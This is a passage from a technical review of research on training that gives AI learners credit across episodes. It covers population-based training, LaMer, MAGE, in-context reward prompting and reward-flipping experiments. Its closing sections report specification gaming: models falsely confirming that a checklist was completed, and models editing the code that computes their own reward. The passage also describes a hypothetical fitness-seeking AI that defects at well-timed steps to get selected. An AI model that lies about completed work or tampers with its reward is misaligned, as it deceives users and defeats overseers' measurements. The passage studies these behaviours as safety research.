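In the game, the outer loop overcame a gradient that pushed the other way at every step. But the game is unusually easy for an outer loop, so this may be only weak evidence against Carlsmith's view that such loops often select only weakly. The whole policy is one number, and a large population includes some agents that almost always cooperate from the start. The copying also acts on the weights, many times in each run. Krueger and colleagues say these last two features give population-based training more control than most methods that tune a learning algorithm.

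Carlsmith's StarCraft example, by contrast, involves a single selection among 1,000 agents, which conveys at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits of information. That is enough to find a disposition that one agent in 1,000 already has, but far too little to build a complicated strategy that none of them has. Repeated selection with further training in between could do more.

The same reasoning applies to researchers who train several models and keep the best. Carlsmith's decision to set this loop aside seems right if the researchers compare a few dozen models on episodes that start afresh, because a sacrifice in one episode then can't improve the score in another. His decision is less reassuring if they compare long runs in an environment that keeps its state, and even less so if each new model starts from the weights of the last winner, as in population-based training.

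Context swapping would not help against this kind of selection. Within one run, swapping means that each learner's cooperation benefits a rival. But a run in which everybody cooperates still averages 0 per step, and a run in which everybody defects averages −1/2. A researcher who picked the run with the highest average reward would pick the cooperators. To prevent this, the researcher would have to choose by a score that, unlike the average reward, ignores the effects of earlier actions.

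An outer loop can also act through gradient descent. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which people use a language model and share the outputs that worked, and developers train the next model on what was shared. The paper simulates this loop with Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on three kinds of planning puzzle with 1,000 tasks each. A program checked the model's solutions, and only correct ones went into the next round of training. After five rounds, the number of solved tasks had roughly tripled for two kinds of puzzle and risen fivefold for the third. On block-stacking tasks, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35.

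They prove that this filtering is equivalent to REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for every output that passes and 0 for the rest, because a rewarded output causes the same update as imitating it and the others cause no update. Outputs from older models need an additional weighting. People who decide what to share are therefore setting a reward, usually without knowing it, and Corrêa and colleagues warn that this reward could conflict with the model's safety training.

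Their experiment doesn't reward sacrifices across tasks, because the program checks each solution by itself. Real users might filter differently, for example by sharing only code that still works well after six months. The next model's training would then favour whatever made the code last, even if every conversation in its original training ended within minutes. The span over which this loop gives credit depends on how long users wait before deciding what to keep, and the developer may have no record of that.

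### Selected habits and learned goals

One objection to drawing conclusions about planning from these experiments is that an outer loop selects behaviours, not goals. This is clearly true in the game, where the policy is a single probability and does not represent future steps. It would cooperate just as often if the game ended after the current step, whereas an agent that planned ahead would defect. These learners therefore show no planning by the test proposed for the maze's side passage.

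In more capable systems, the same behaviour can come from different goals. *The behavioral selection model*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that we should expect AI systems to have patterns of thought that cause behaviour that gets those patterns selected. A learner selected for cooperating might cooperate out of habit, to increase its total reward, or because it wants the outer loop to copy it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the last type as an AI that wants to be selected for deployment by any means, including giving up reward.

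These motives would lead to different behavior if a learner could count steps. With an interval of ten steps, population-based training ranks the learners only on the tenth. A learner optimizing to be copied could cooperate on the ninth step and defect on the tenth, earning 1/2 on that step and outranking a steady cooperator, which earns 0. It could ignore the first eight steps. The unit test can't detect this strategy because its learners can't represent it. With learners that can, the same outer loop might select for well-timed defection instead of steady cooperation.

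The objection therefore limits what the results imply about an agent's plans, but not what they imply about the training method. A developer who relies on a discount of 0 expects learners not to give up immediate reward for reward at later steps, but many of these learners did. Whether they would still do so in unfamiliar situations depends on what they learned, and their cooperation in the game doesn't show what that was.

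One of the test's designers has since proposed trying it on language models, in the LessWrong post *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*. A consequence-blind system, in the post's terms, doesn't act on incentives to influence its environment. Training a model to predict existing text should produce such a system, since its predictions don't change the text. The test is difficult to apply because it evaluates learning algorithms, and an already trained model must somehow be told what to maximize. A model might also cooperate simply because it imitates people who think ahead, which a commenter considers a central obstacle. A reply suggests using situations far from the training data, perhaps in an invented language.

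For a language model that is still training on rewards, a developer could avoid much of this difficulty by making the game part of the training. The model would then learn the goal from the rewards, and the developer could compare its rate of cooperation before and after this training. A rise would be hard to attribute to imitation, since the model would have learned from the same human text before both measurements. The trial would need to include every outer loop, even the final choice among models, because in Krueger and colleagues' experiments the inner algorithm passed when they tested it alone.

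## Language-model agents trained over several attempts, LaMer and MAGE

In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, Krueger and colleagues gave later rewards no weight, but an outer loop restored their influence. Since late 2025, several research groups have deliberately given later rewards weight when training language models to act as agents. These agents play puzzle games, shop on simulated websites or search for information, one text command at a time. Two of these training methods, LaMer and MAGE, let a model attempt the same task several times and credit its early attempts for success in later ones.

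### From parallel attempts to sequential ones

Reinforcement learning for language-model agents usually samples a group of attempts at one task. The attempts start from the same state and run independently, so the model can't use what it found out in one attempt during another. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average and makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. A variant, GiGPO, also compares the actions the model took in the same state in different attempts.

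Suppose 6 of 24 attempts succeed and earn 10 each, while the rest earn nothing. The average is 2.5, so each success counts as 7.5 above average and each failure as 2.5 below. If the model discovers something useful during a failed attempt, that attempt still counts as 2.5 below average, because no other attempt can benefit from the discovery.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaMer, which runs attempts at a task one after another. Each attempt is an episode, and together the attempts make up a trial, which ends at the first success or after the third attempt. After a failed attempt, the model is prompted to write a reflection that identifies its mistakes and sets out a better plan. The environment then returns to the same initial state, and the model tries again with its earlier actions and reflections in its context.

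For an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$, counting attempts from zero, LaMer defines the return as

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}.$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end of the same attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the discounted reward of a whole later attempt, and $N$ is the maximum number of attempts. The discount between attempts, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, is 0.6 by default. The reward is 10 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. If we ignore the discount within attempts, an action in the first attempt gets credit of 10 if that attempt succeeds, 6 if the second does and 3.6 if the third does.

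RL² discounts rewards at every time step, so when a maze run is long, rewards from the next run count for little. LaMer weights rewards from the next attempt at 60%, regardless of how many steps remain in the current one. This is slightly above the 50% at which exploring became worthwhile in the two-arm example.

### What an agent can gain by exploring

Because a trial stops at the first success, what the agent learns in an attempt is useful only if that attempt fails. The agent can't gain by failing on purpose, since success now earns 10 and success on the next attempt earns a credit of at most 6. But it can gain by accepting a lower chance of success now in order to learn more for later attempts.

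Consider a trial with two attempts. If the agent goes straight for the goal, it succeeds with probability $p$ on the first attempt and, if that fails, with probability $q$ on the second. If it explores first, these probabilities become $p'$ and $q'$. Exploring pays when

$$\gamma_{\text{traj}}\big[(1-p')\,q' - (1-p)\,q\big] > p - p'.$$

Suppose the direct approach succeeds half the time on each attempt, and exploring on the first attempt raises the chance of success on the second to 80%. With a discount of 0.6, the direct approach is worth 0.65 of an immediate success. Exploring is worth 0.69 if it lowers the chance of success on the first attempt to 40%, but only 0.64 if it lowers it to 30%, so the agent has a reason to explore only in the first case.

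### What LaMer's agents learned

Jiang and colleagues used LaMer to train Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. For each task they sampled 8 trials of up to 3 attempts, and compared this with ordinary training on 24 independent attempts. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the attempts within a trial can't run in parallel.

In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets on a fully visible board. In MineSweeper, it must open every safe cell, and opening a mine ends the attempt. In Webshop, it must find and buy a product that matches a description. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Jiang and colleagues' agents solved within one, two and three attempts. GiGPO was the strongest of the ordinary training methods.

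| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

Within three attempts, LaMer leads by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) The GiGPO agents gained almost nothing from further attempts, probably because they tended to repeat themselves. Jiang and colleagues found that action sequences varied most in the untrained model, less in LaMer and least in the ordinarily trained model.

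Varied guesses alone could account for part of LaMer's lead. Any agent that varies its guesses will solve more tasks in three attempts than in one. If an agent without memory had a 44.1% chance on every MineSweeper attempt, it would succeed within three attempts 82.5% of the time, which is more than LaMer's 74.4%. Real boards differ in difficulty, which lowers the 82.5% figure. Still, the rise from 44.1% to 74.4% doesn't by itself show that LaMer's agent learned from its failures.

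Giving the GiGPO agents the same reflections and history at test time brought them to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on MineSweeper, and lowered their Webshop score slightly to 74.0%. Adding memory after training therefore closes only part of the gap. However, these agents had not been trained to use that memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cross-episode credit. Isolating it would require training two agents with memory and giving only one of them credit for later attempts.

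Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on a different kind of task in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*. Their agent, MR-Search, answers a question using a search tool, reflects, and then tries again without being told whether its answer was right. Rewards from later attempts normally count in full toward the credit for earlier ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, the agent answered an average of 46.0% of questions correctly across seven question sets. Accuracy fell to 43.8% when Xiao and colleagues set the discount between attempts to zero, which removes the credit from later attempts. They report two averages for ordinary single-attempt training, 42.1% and 43.5%. With either as the baseline, credit from later attempts accounts for at least half of the improvement.

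They also tried removing the reward from the first two of four attempts, as in E-RL². This lowered accuracy on all seven sets but raised it from 41.3% to 43.2% on an eighth, which requires longer searches. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that the best discount depends on the task. Of the values they tried, intermediate ones such as 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and Webshop, while a larger value such as 0.9 helped on MineSweeper.

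LaMer's agents also did better than ordinarily trained agents on unfamiliar tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four types of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer's success rate was 81.0% at cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and 50.2% at placing two objects, compared with 36.0%. LaMer also did better on harder versions of the two board games, by 10 percentage points with the most boxes and 5 with the most mines.

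### Did the agents sacrifice the first attempt?

On the first attempt, LaMer's success rate was 7.9 points lower than GiGPO's on MineSweeper and 5.6 points lower on Webshop. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as active exploration in early attempts that improves later ones. The Sokoban result fits this interpretation, because Sokoban's fully visible board leaves little to discover and LaMer did no worse than GiGPO on its first attempt.

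However, LaMer may have done worse on first attempts simply because it trained on fewer of them, 8 per task in each update compared with 24 for the ordinary method. The deficit also disappeared when Jiang and colleagues trained another model, Llama 3.1 8B. With that model, LaMer succeeded on the first attempt at MineSweeper 47.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for GiGPO. It is therefore uncertain whether the agents learned to sacrifice success on the first attempt.

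A better test would compare the same agent's first attempt when more attempts will follow and when none will, as Bauer and colleagues did with the Adaptive Agent. LaMer's published prompts don't mention how many attempts remain, so the test would require adding that number and probably training the model to use it. Without it, an agent that has learned to explore first will also explore when a user gives it only one attempt.

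### Reflections as trained memory

LaMer trains the model to write reflections by crediting them with the reward of the next attempt. A reflection earns no reward in the attempt it describes, which has already ended, so all of its credit crosses an episode boundary.

To find out which part of the memory mattered, Jiang and colleagues trained agents with three kinds of memory and measured their success within three attempts:

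| What the agent keeps | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past actions and observations | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Agents that kept only their reflections did best on every task, perhaps because the reflections are shorter and more focused than the full record. Reflections made the largest difference on Sokoban, where an agent trying again benefits more from a better plan than from new information.

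Since the reflections are in plain English, a developer can read what passes from one attempt to the next, which is impossible with RL²'s hidden state. But training rewards a reflection for the success that follows it, whether or not it is accurate. In one MineSweeper example from the paper, the model recommends a cell because it isn't next to any revealed cell, then says the same cell is next to a revealed 2. A developer may learn little from reading such a reflection about how it affects the next attempt.

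Training a memory doesn't require credit from later episodes. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) trains one model to write instructions for a second model, whose weights stay fixed. The first model reads a record of the second model's attempts at a batch of tasks and writes instructions meant for new tasks. Shalev and colleagues score the instructions by replaying the old batch with them. Results on later tasks don't affect the score, though the instructions carry over to those tasks.

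In *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), a separate controller decides how an agent stores and retrieves its experience. The controller receives its reward at the end of each task, so it gets no credit for tidying the memory in ways that help only with later tasks. In both systems, memory spans many tasks, but the agent's actions in one task are not credited with rewards from later tasks.

### MAGE and reward for improvement

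Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, kept LaMer's three attempts and written reflections but changed the reward. They wanted agents that use early games to find an opponent's weaknesses and exploit them by the last game. Each attempt therefore earns its improvement over the previous one. If $R_n$ is the reward of attempt $n$, counting from one, and $R_0$ is zero, the improvement is

$$D_n = R_n - R_{n-1}.$$

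Without discounting, the improvements over three attempts add up to

$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3.$$

The rewards from the first two attempts cancel out, so an agent that fails twice and then succeeds gets the same total as one that succeeds three times. The agent can therefore give up any amount of reward in the first two attempts to do better in the third, as E-RL² allows in its exploratory episodes. But it gains nothing by failing on purpose, because the larger improvement afterward only makes up for the earlier loss.

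But Yang and colleagues trained with a discount of 0.6 between attempts, and then the rewards no longer cancel. If each improvement counts once, with the usual discount, the total is

$$D_1 + 0.6\,D_2 + 0.36\,D_3 = 0.4\,R_1 + 0.24\,R_2 + 0.36\,R_3.$$

With the discount, MAGE gives the first attempt slightly more weight than the last. Yang and colleagues write that their objective gives the agent no incentive to maximize reward in the first two attempts, but this is true only without the discount. MAGE still puts relatively more weight on later attempts than LaMer, which gives the three rewards weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.36.

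The published formula for the return complicates this further:

$$G_{n,t} = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma_{\text{step}}^{\,t'-t}\, \tilde{r}_{n,t'} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, G_{m,0}.$$

The first sum is the reward within the attempt, where $\tilde{r}$ is zero until the last step and then equals the improvement $D_n$. The second sum adds the full return $G_{m,0}$ of each later attempt, which already includes the attempts after it. LaMer's formula adds only the reward of each later attempt by itself. In MAGE's version, an action in the first attempt therefore gets credit for the third improvement twice, once directly and once through the second attempt's return. Ignoring the discount within attempts, its return is

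$$D_1 + \gamma D_2 + 2\gamma^2 D_3 = 0.4\,R_1 - 0.12\,R_2 + 0.72\,R_3 \quad \text{for } \gamma = 0.6.$$

Taken literally, this formula penalizes actions in the first attempt that help the second but not the third, as it would with any discount factor above one half. Without discounting, the return for such an action would be $2R_3 - R_2$ instead of $R_3$. The repeated counting gets worse in longer trials, because an improvement $k$ attempts later gets a weight of $2^{k-1}\gamma^k$. With a discount factor of 0.6, the weight rises from 0.6 for the next attempt to 0.72 for the second and 0.86 for the third.

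The formula may contain a mistake, since Yang and colleagues describe it as inspired by LaMer's. Their released code would show which version they used in training. The two versions weight early rewards quite differently, so a verbal description of the objective is not enough to establish an agent's credit horizon.

### MAGE's results

For the competitive games, Yang and colleagues trained the agent against a pool of opponents with fixed strategies. The agent isn't told which opponent it faces and has to infer this from earlier games. They call this method population-based training, but it doesn't copy successful learners over unsuccessful ones. During training, they compared each attempt only with other attempts against the same opponent. Mixing opponents in these comparisons lowered success at tic-tac-toe from 67.2% to 54.7%.

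The main results, again with Qwen3-4B, were as follows:

| Task | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 65.6 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| ALFWorld | 88.3 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| Sokoban | 71.9 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| Webshop | 79.7 | 70.3 | 100.0 |

Kuhn poker is a simplified three-card poker game, and an agent could achieve at most 65.6% in this test. Yang and colleagues present the figures as final-episode performance, but their stated measure is the share of tasks that the agent has solved at least once so far. This share can't fall with more attempts, and an agent that wins the first game and loses the last still counts as successful. The measure therefore doesn't match an objective designed around the last attempt.

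On Webshop, MAGE's success rate rose from 66.4% on the first attempt to 100% by the fifth. An agent without memory that had a 66.4% chance of success on each attempt would reach 99.6% by the fifth, if all the tasks were equally hard. As with LaMer, some of the improvement could come from varied guessing.

The comparison with LaMer also depends on whose experiments are used. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, LaMer solved 89.1% of Webshop tasks within three attempts and did better than GiGPO on both Webshop and Sokoban. In Yang and colleagues' version, it solved 70.3% of Webshop tasks and did worse than GiGPO on both.

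The most informative experiment compares three rewards while keeping the sequence of attempts the same. Rewarding improvement gave the best final results. Rewarding each attempt's result and crediting earlier attempts for it, as LaMer does, came close on ALFWorld, but on Webshop scores rose only about 0.8 points across attempts. When each attempt got credit only for its own reward, the agents still improved between attempts but ended up with lower scores, as one would expect when agents can remember earlier attempts but get no credit across episodes.

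### Longer series and different tasks

LaMer's trials end at the first success, which limits what the agent can gain from exploring. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit with a method called ORBIT. Its agents play three episodes regardless of the results, and the reward is the undiscounted number of successes. A discovery made during a successful episode can then help in the next one. ORBIT doesn't prompt the agent to write reflections, so the agent has only the record of its earlier episodes.

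The agents were trained on five games, including Wordle and blackjack, and tested on two new ones. In the third episode, an agent with 8 billion parameters succeeded in 55% of mazes, compared with 45% for an agent trained on single episodes. At Mastermind, a code-breaking game, the success rates were 59% and 21%. Because these rates count only the third episode, they are better evidence of learning than the share of tasks solved at least once.

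In a model with 14 billion parameters, success in the first episode could fall while success in later episodes rose. Lin, Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models may spend the first episode gathering information. But for this comparison they picked the checkpoint from each training run that did best in the third episode. This favours checkpoints that do worse at the start and better at the end, so it could have contributed to the drop.

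Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, extended credit assignment across different tasks. Their agent solves a series of tasks in the same environment and writes itself a hint after each one. In one type of environment, it has to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, using four buttons whose directions are shuffled for each new environment. A single task may be too short for the agent to work out the directions, so a good hint records what it has learned about them for later tasks.

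The return for an action is the average reward of the current task and the tasks after it. In a series of four tasks, three quarters of the return for an action in the first therefore comes from the later three. The hints earn only a small reward for correct formatting, so nearly all of their credit comes from later tasks. Training Qwen3-8B this way raised success on the first task from 18% to 45% and on the fourth from 28% to 76%.

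### When attempts are no longer independent

Ordinary group sampling draws each attempt separately, and nothing that happens in one attempt affects the reward of another. A reasonable safety argument is that such training never teaches the model to give up reward in one attempt for the sake of the next, as long as no further outer loop compares longer runs. This argument fails for LaMer, MAGE, MR-Search and ORBIT, which reward the model for making later attempts succeed. In *Connect the Dots*, it fails even for separate tasks.

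To tell the two kinds of training apart, a developer would have to check whether the attempts run in parallel or in sequence, what text passes between them, and which later rewards count toward the return of an earlier action. As with RL², inspecting the environment would not reveal the difference, and the number of attempts per update can be the same in both.

The trials are still short. Most of these methods train on three or four episodes in a row, and each trial starts without memory of the previous one. The short length is partly a practical limit. Lin, Zhu and colleagues chose three episodes so that the whole record would fit into a context of about 32,000 tokens, and they propose longer series for models with longer contexts. MR-Search was trained on three attempts but, like the Adaptive Agent, kept improving when given more than it was trained on.

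None of these papers reports that a developer has used such training for a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Xiao and colleagues leave frontier models to future work, and Chen, Shi and colleagues list the integration of their method into existing training pipelines as an open question. The models trained in these experiments had 3 to 27 billion parameters. However, *Connect the Dots* has several authors at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and their 27-billion-parameter version roughly matched the company's Qwen3.8-Max on three simulated science and engineering tasks. This gives developers a commercial reason to try the method, regardless of how it affects the independence of attempts.

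## Language models that improve from rewards in the prompt without further training

LaMer and MAGE train a model to use its earlier attempts. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and write a short program that copies the earlier attempts and their scores into the next prompt. Nothing inside the model carries over between attempts, so without this copying, each attempt would start from the same position as the first. These systems often improve with repeated attempts, but researchers disagree about how much the scores contribute.

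### Reward prompting

In *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025), a language model responds to a task, and a program stores the response with a number labelled "Reward". The next prompt contains the task, as many stored attempts as fit, and an instruction. The instruction tells the model either to explore, by giving a response that differs from every earlier one, or to exploit, by using the earlier attempts to earn a higher reward. One version of the method alternates between the two instructions, and another lets the model choose.

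One test was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 attempted 100 problems. After each step, a second copy of GPT-4.1 supplied the reward by rating, from 0 to 3, whether 24 could still be reached. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, one attempt computed 9 + 10 = 19, then 19 − 13 = 6, then 6 + 4 = 10. The first two steps earned 3 each and the last earned 0. The record therefore shows that the mistake was in the last step, where multiplying 6 by 4 would have made 24.

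Another test used ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments that rewards each completed subgoal. Song and colleagues compared their method with three others. Best-of-N makes independent attempts and keeps the best one. Self-Refine has the model criticize its own work, and Reflexion has it write a reflection after seeing the reward. The table gives the percentage of Game of 24 problems solved at least once in 50 attempts, and the average of the best ScienceWorld scores, out of 100.

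| Method | Game of 24 | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 49 | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44 | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47 | 83 |
| Reward prompting, alternating instructions | 90 | 88 |
| Reward prompting, model chooses | 84 | 87 |

Reward prompting had a smaller lead, or none, on some other tasks. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode solved 80% with reward prompting and 83% with Self-Refine.

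As with LaMer, varied guessing alone could raise these scores. Song and colleagues tested this by using the exploration instruction every time and leaving out the rewards, and the results were much worse. Performance also fell when they set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. They conclude that the model maximizes the reward and that reinforcement learning emerges while the model is in use, since the system improves with experience and gets worse without reward, as a reinforcement learning algorithm would.

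They also tried a task that the model could not solve from what it already knew. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to write their abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44 on average, while reward prompting reached 0.59 over 200 rounds. This is good evidence that something in the record helped, but a longer abstract can score higher without being more accurate, because the reward doesn't penalize extra words. Comparing the lengths of early and late abstracts would show how much of the gain came from added length.

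Song and colleagues also randomly assigned rewards of 1 or 10 to earlier responses and measured how much attention Qwen3-32B gave each response. Attention varied with the reward in 29% of the 2,048 components examined, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The rewards evidently affect the model's internal processing, but this doesn't establish that they improve its responses.

### Rewards from a majority vote

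A program needs a score to put in the prompt, but in ordinary use nobody knows the right answer. *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo et al., 2026) generates the reward from the model's own answers. For each new question, a program finds similar questions that have no answer key. The model answers each of these eight times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The model receives a note on whether each answer matched the most common one, and writes feedback on its reasoning. It then answers the original question with this record in its context, and a final vote picks the answer. *TR-ICRL* carries memory from one question to another, rather than between attempts at the same question as reward prompting does.

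On AIME problems from 2024, accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B rose from 7.9% to 18.8%. The majority answer was right only 17% of the time, yet 72% of the reward messages were correct. Jiang, Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky reward". A wrong answer usually differs from the majority answer even when the majority is also wrong, so the program correctly rejects it. But 72% is not high for this task. If a model gets 8% of the questions right, a program that rejected every answer would be correct 92% of the time, but it wouldn't help the model tell good answers from bad ones.

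They also replaced the rewards with spurious ones. In one set of tests, accuracy ranged from 70% to 71.5% with the majority-vote rewards and mostly stayed below 69% with spurious rewards. Correct rewards therefore helped, but the model did better even with spurious rewards than without any of this context, so some of the improvement must have come from something else. More context did not always help. With Qwen3-8B on another set of mathematics problems, accuracy after six and after ten questions was below the starting level.

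### Flipping the rewards

If the model is optimizing the reward, flipping the rewards should make it perform worse. Kwon, Koh and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026), using two sets of programming problems and ScienceWorld. In programming, the reward was the share of tests that the code passed. They ran the same procedure with true, flipped, random and no rewards, using Qwen3.5-9B and 40 tasks from each set.

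With true rewards, the model clearly did better than without memory. It improved about as much with random or missing rewards as with true ones. With flipped rewards, which label the best attempts as the worst, its results were still well above those without memory, and closer to those with true rewards than to those without memory.

The data don't rule out a moderate effect of reward. On one programming set, the final score was 3.7 percentage points higher with true rewards than with no rewards (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 13.0). Kwon and colleagues describe the conditions as indistinguishable but say that this doesn't prove the effect is zero.

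In these runs, the model's later attempts could differ between conditions, so the memories differed too. A second experiment fixed the memory at five attempts and changed only the rewards. It tested six models on 60 programming tasks, for a total of 360 task-model pairs. Memory with true rewards did not improve performance in 213 pairs. It did in another 133, but flipped or random rewards worked at least as well. True rewards beat both flipped and random rewards in only 14 pairs.

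This count probably understates the influence of reward somewhat, because ties go into the group of 133. If a model solves a task perfectly with both true and flipped rewards, we can't tell from that task whether it used them. GPT-5-mini, the stronger model, got more out of its memory than Llama-3.1-8B but wasn't noticeably more sensitive to reward. It improved on 39 of its 60 tasks and Llama-3.1-8B on only 10, but the true rewards made the difference on just two tasks for each model.

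### Copying what is in the prompt

To find out what the memory does instead, Kwon and colleagues measured how often Qwen3.5-9B reproduced an earlier program. Without memory, 16.3% of its outputs matched one of ten stored attempts by chance. When the prompt contained these attempts without rewards, 34.3% did. The table shows how often the model reproduced the worst and the best of the ten.

| What the prompt contains | Worst attempt | Best attempt |
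|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Attempts with this attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

The rewards shifted the model in the direction that reinforcement learning would, but the model was still more than three times as likely to produce a failed program when the prompt showed that program with its low reward as it was without any memory. Position in the list mattered more than reward, and moving the best attempt to the end raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%. Telling the model not to imitate repeated failures hardly reduced copying.

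Kwon and colleagues also found that the reward affects the probabilities the model assigns to tokens less than the attempt itself does. Including the worst attempt in the prompt raised the average log-probability of its tokens by 0.416, which makes each token about 1.5 times as likely. Adding a reward, compared with giving none, changed this increase by at most 0.058, or 14% of 0.416. Relabelling the worst attempt as the best changed the increase from 0.360 to 0.474, a difference of 0.114, or 27% of 0.416.

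They conclude that this is ordinary in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples, rather than reinforcement learning. In a further test, scrambling the stored programs or inserting errors into them didn't reduce the scores, while replacing them with programs for a different task roughly halved them. The test had no condition without memory, so we can't tell how much the scrambled programs helped.

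### How the two results fit together

Reward prompting and the flipping experiments differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement. Song and colleagues got their best results from GPT-4.1 with up to 50 attempts, often with a reward for each step. Kwon and colleagues used models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and mid-range commercial models, such as GPT-5-mini. They gave one total reward per attempt, and for programming tasks the prompt held at most ten attempts. A total is less useful than the ratings of each step in the Game of 24, because from those the model can tell which step to change.

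The wording of the rewards may also matter. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with four phrases ranging from "failure" to "success", flipping the phrases did lower performance. Their experiments did not cover models above 100 billion parameters, models trained specifically to learn from rewards in context, or systems that store summaries instead of raw attempts. Running Song and colleagues' Game of 24 with GPT-4.1 and flipped ratings would be more informative than another comparison of averages. Song and colleagues set the ratings to zero, which marks every step as failed and so differs from both reversing the ratings and removing them.

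Rewards can also influence later attempts without the model reading them. Kwon and colleagues found that the model did better when the program kept the highest-scoring attempts in memory than when it kept the lowest-scoring ones. Because the program selects the attempts, the model only has to copy them. Hiding the scores from the model would therefore not be enough to make each attempt independent if the program still used those scores to choose what goes into the prompt.

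### Gaming that builds up over repeated feedback

Learning from repeated feedback is harmful when the reward favours the wrong behaviour. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. An early study, *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024), gave four OpenAI models tasks that rewarded only gaming. In one task, a user asks whether the team completed a checklist before starting an expensive experiment. Some items are unfinished, and it is too late to do them. The model earns a reward of 1 for falsely confirming that the checklist was completed and −1 for any other outcome. After a low reward, the program prompted the model to reflect on how to do better and let it try again with its earlier attempts in context.

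GPT-4o-mini never gamed this task in 10,240 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of the series with feedback. Chance can't easily explain the difference. Zero in 10,240 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, and at that rate a series of ten independent attempts would include gaming only 0.3% of the time. The three other models rarely gamed the task in single attempts but did so in up to 97% of series. Only models that had received further training edited the code that computed their reward, which was the most serious kind of gaming tested.

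These rates are weak evidence of how often gaming would occur in normal use, because no honest answer could earn a high reward. McKee-Reid and colleagues also point out that not every case was deliberate deception, since models sometimes tried to be helpful by completing the unfinished items themselves. They did not test flipped or missing rewards, so the request to reflect may have mattered more than the numerical reward. Kwon and colleagues' results make this plausible. When they replaced the raw attempts with written reflections, the model reproduced earlier programs in only about 12% of outputs, less than without any memory. Reflection may therefore help a model abandon its earlier approach, which in the checklist task was the honest one.

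The build-up can occur even if the model pursues only the current attempt's reward, because the program preserves what earlier attempts revealed about the scoring. An agent that disregards reward beyond the current episode could therefore start gaming the scoring after several episodes, even if it would not have found out how in the first.

Further training can lead a model to produce in a single attempt behavior that first appeared over such a series. McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate the attempts that finally earned a high reward, leaving out the failed attempts that came before. When they then tested the model on single attempts, it occasionally edited its own reward function in two of three runs. It never did so in the three runs whose training examples came from single attempts, but two of those runs stopped early for lack of successful examples, so the comparison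 is weak.

More recent models can game a task without repeated feedback. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested frontier models in simple grid environments with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Without training on these tasks, the models earned high rewards but did poorly on the hidden measure. Training them on the visible reward widened the gap. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the same tendency in eight settings, three of them involving code. In one setting, the model picks a wrong multiple-choice answer that the prompt describes as likely to score highly. A model that games a task on its fifth attempt may therefore not have learned to do so from the first four, so researchers have to compare that attempt with a first attempt by the same model.

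### Would the model give up reward for a later attempt?

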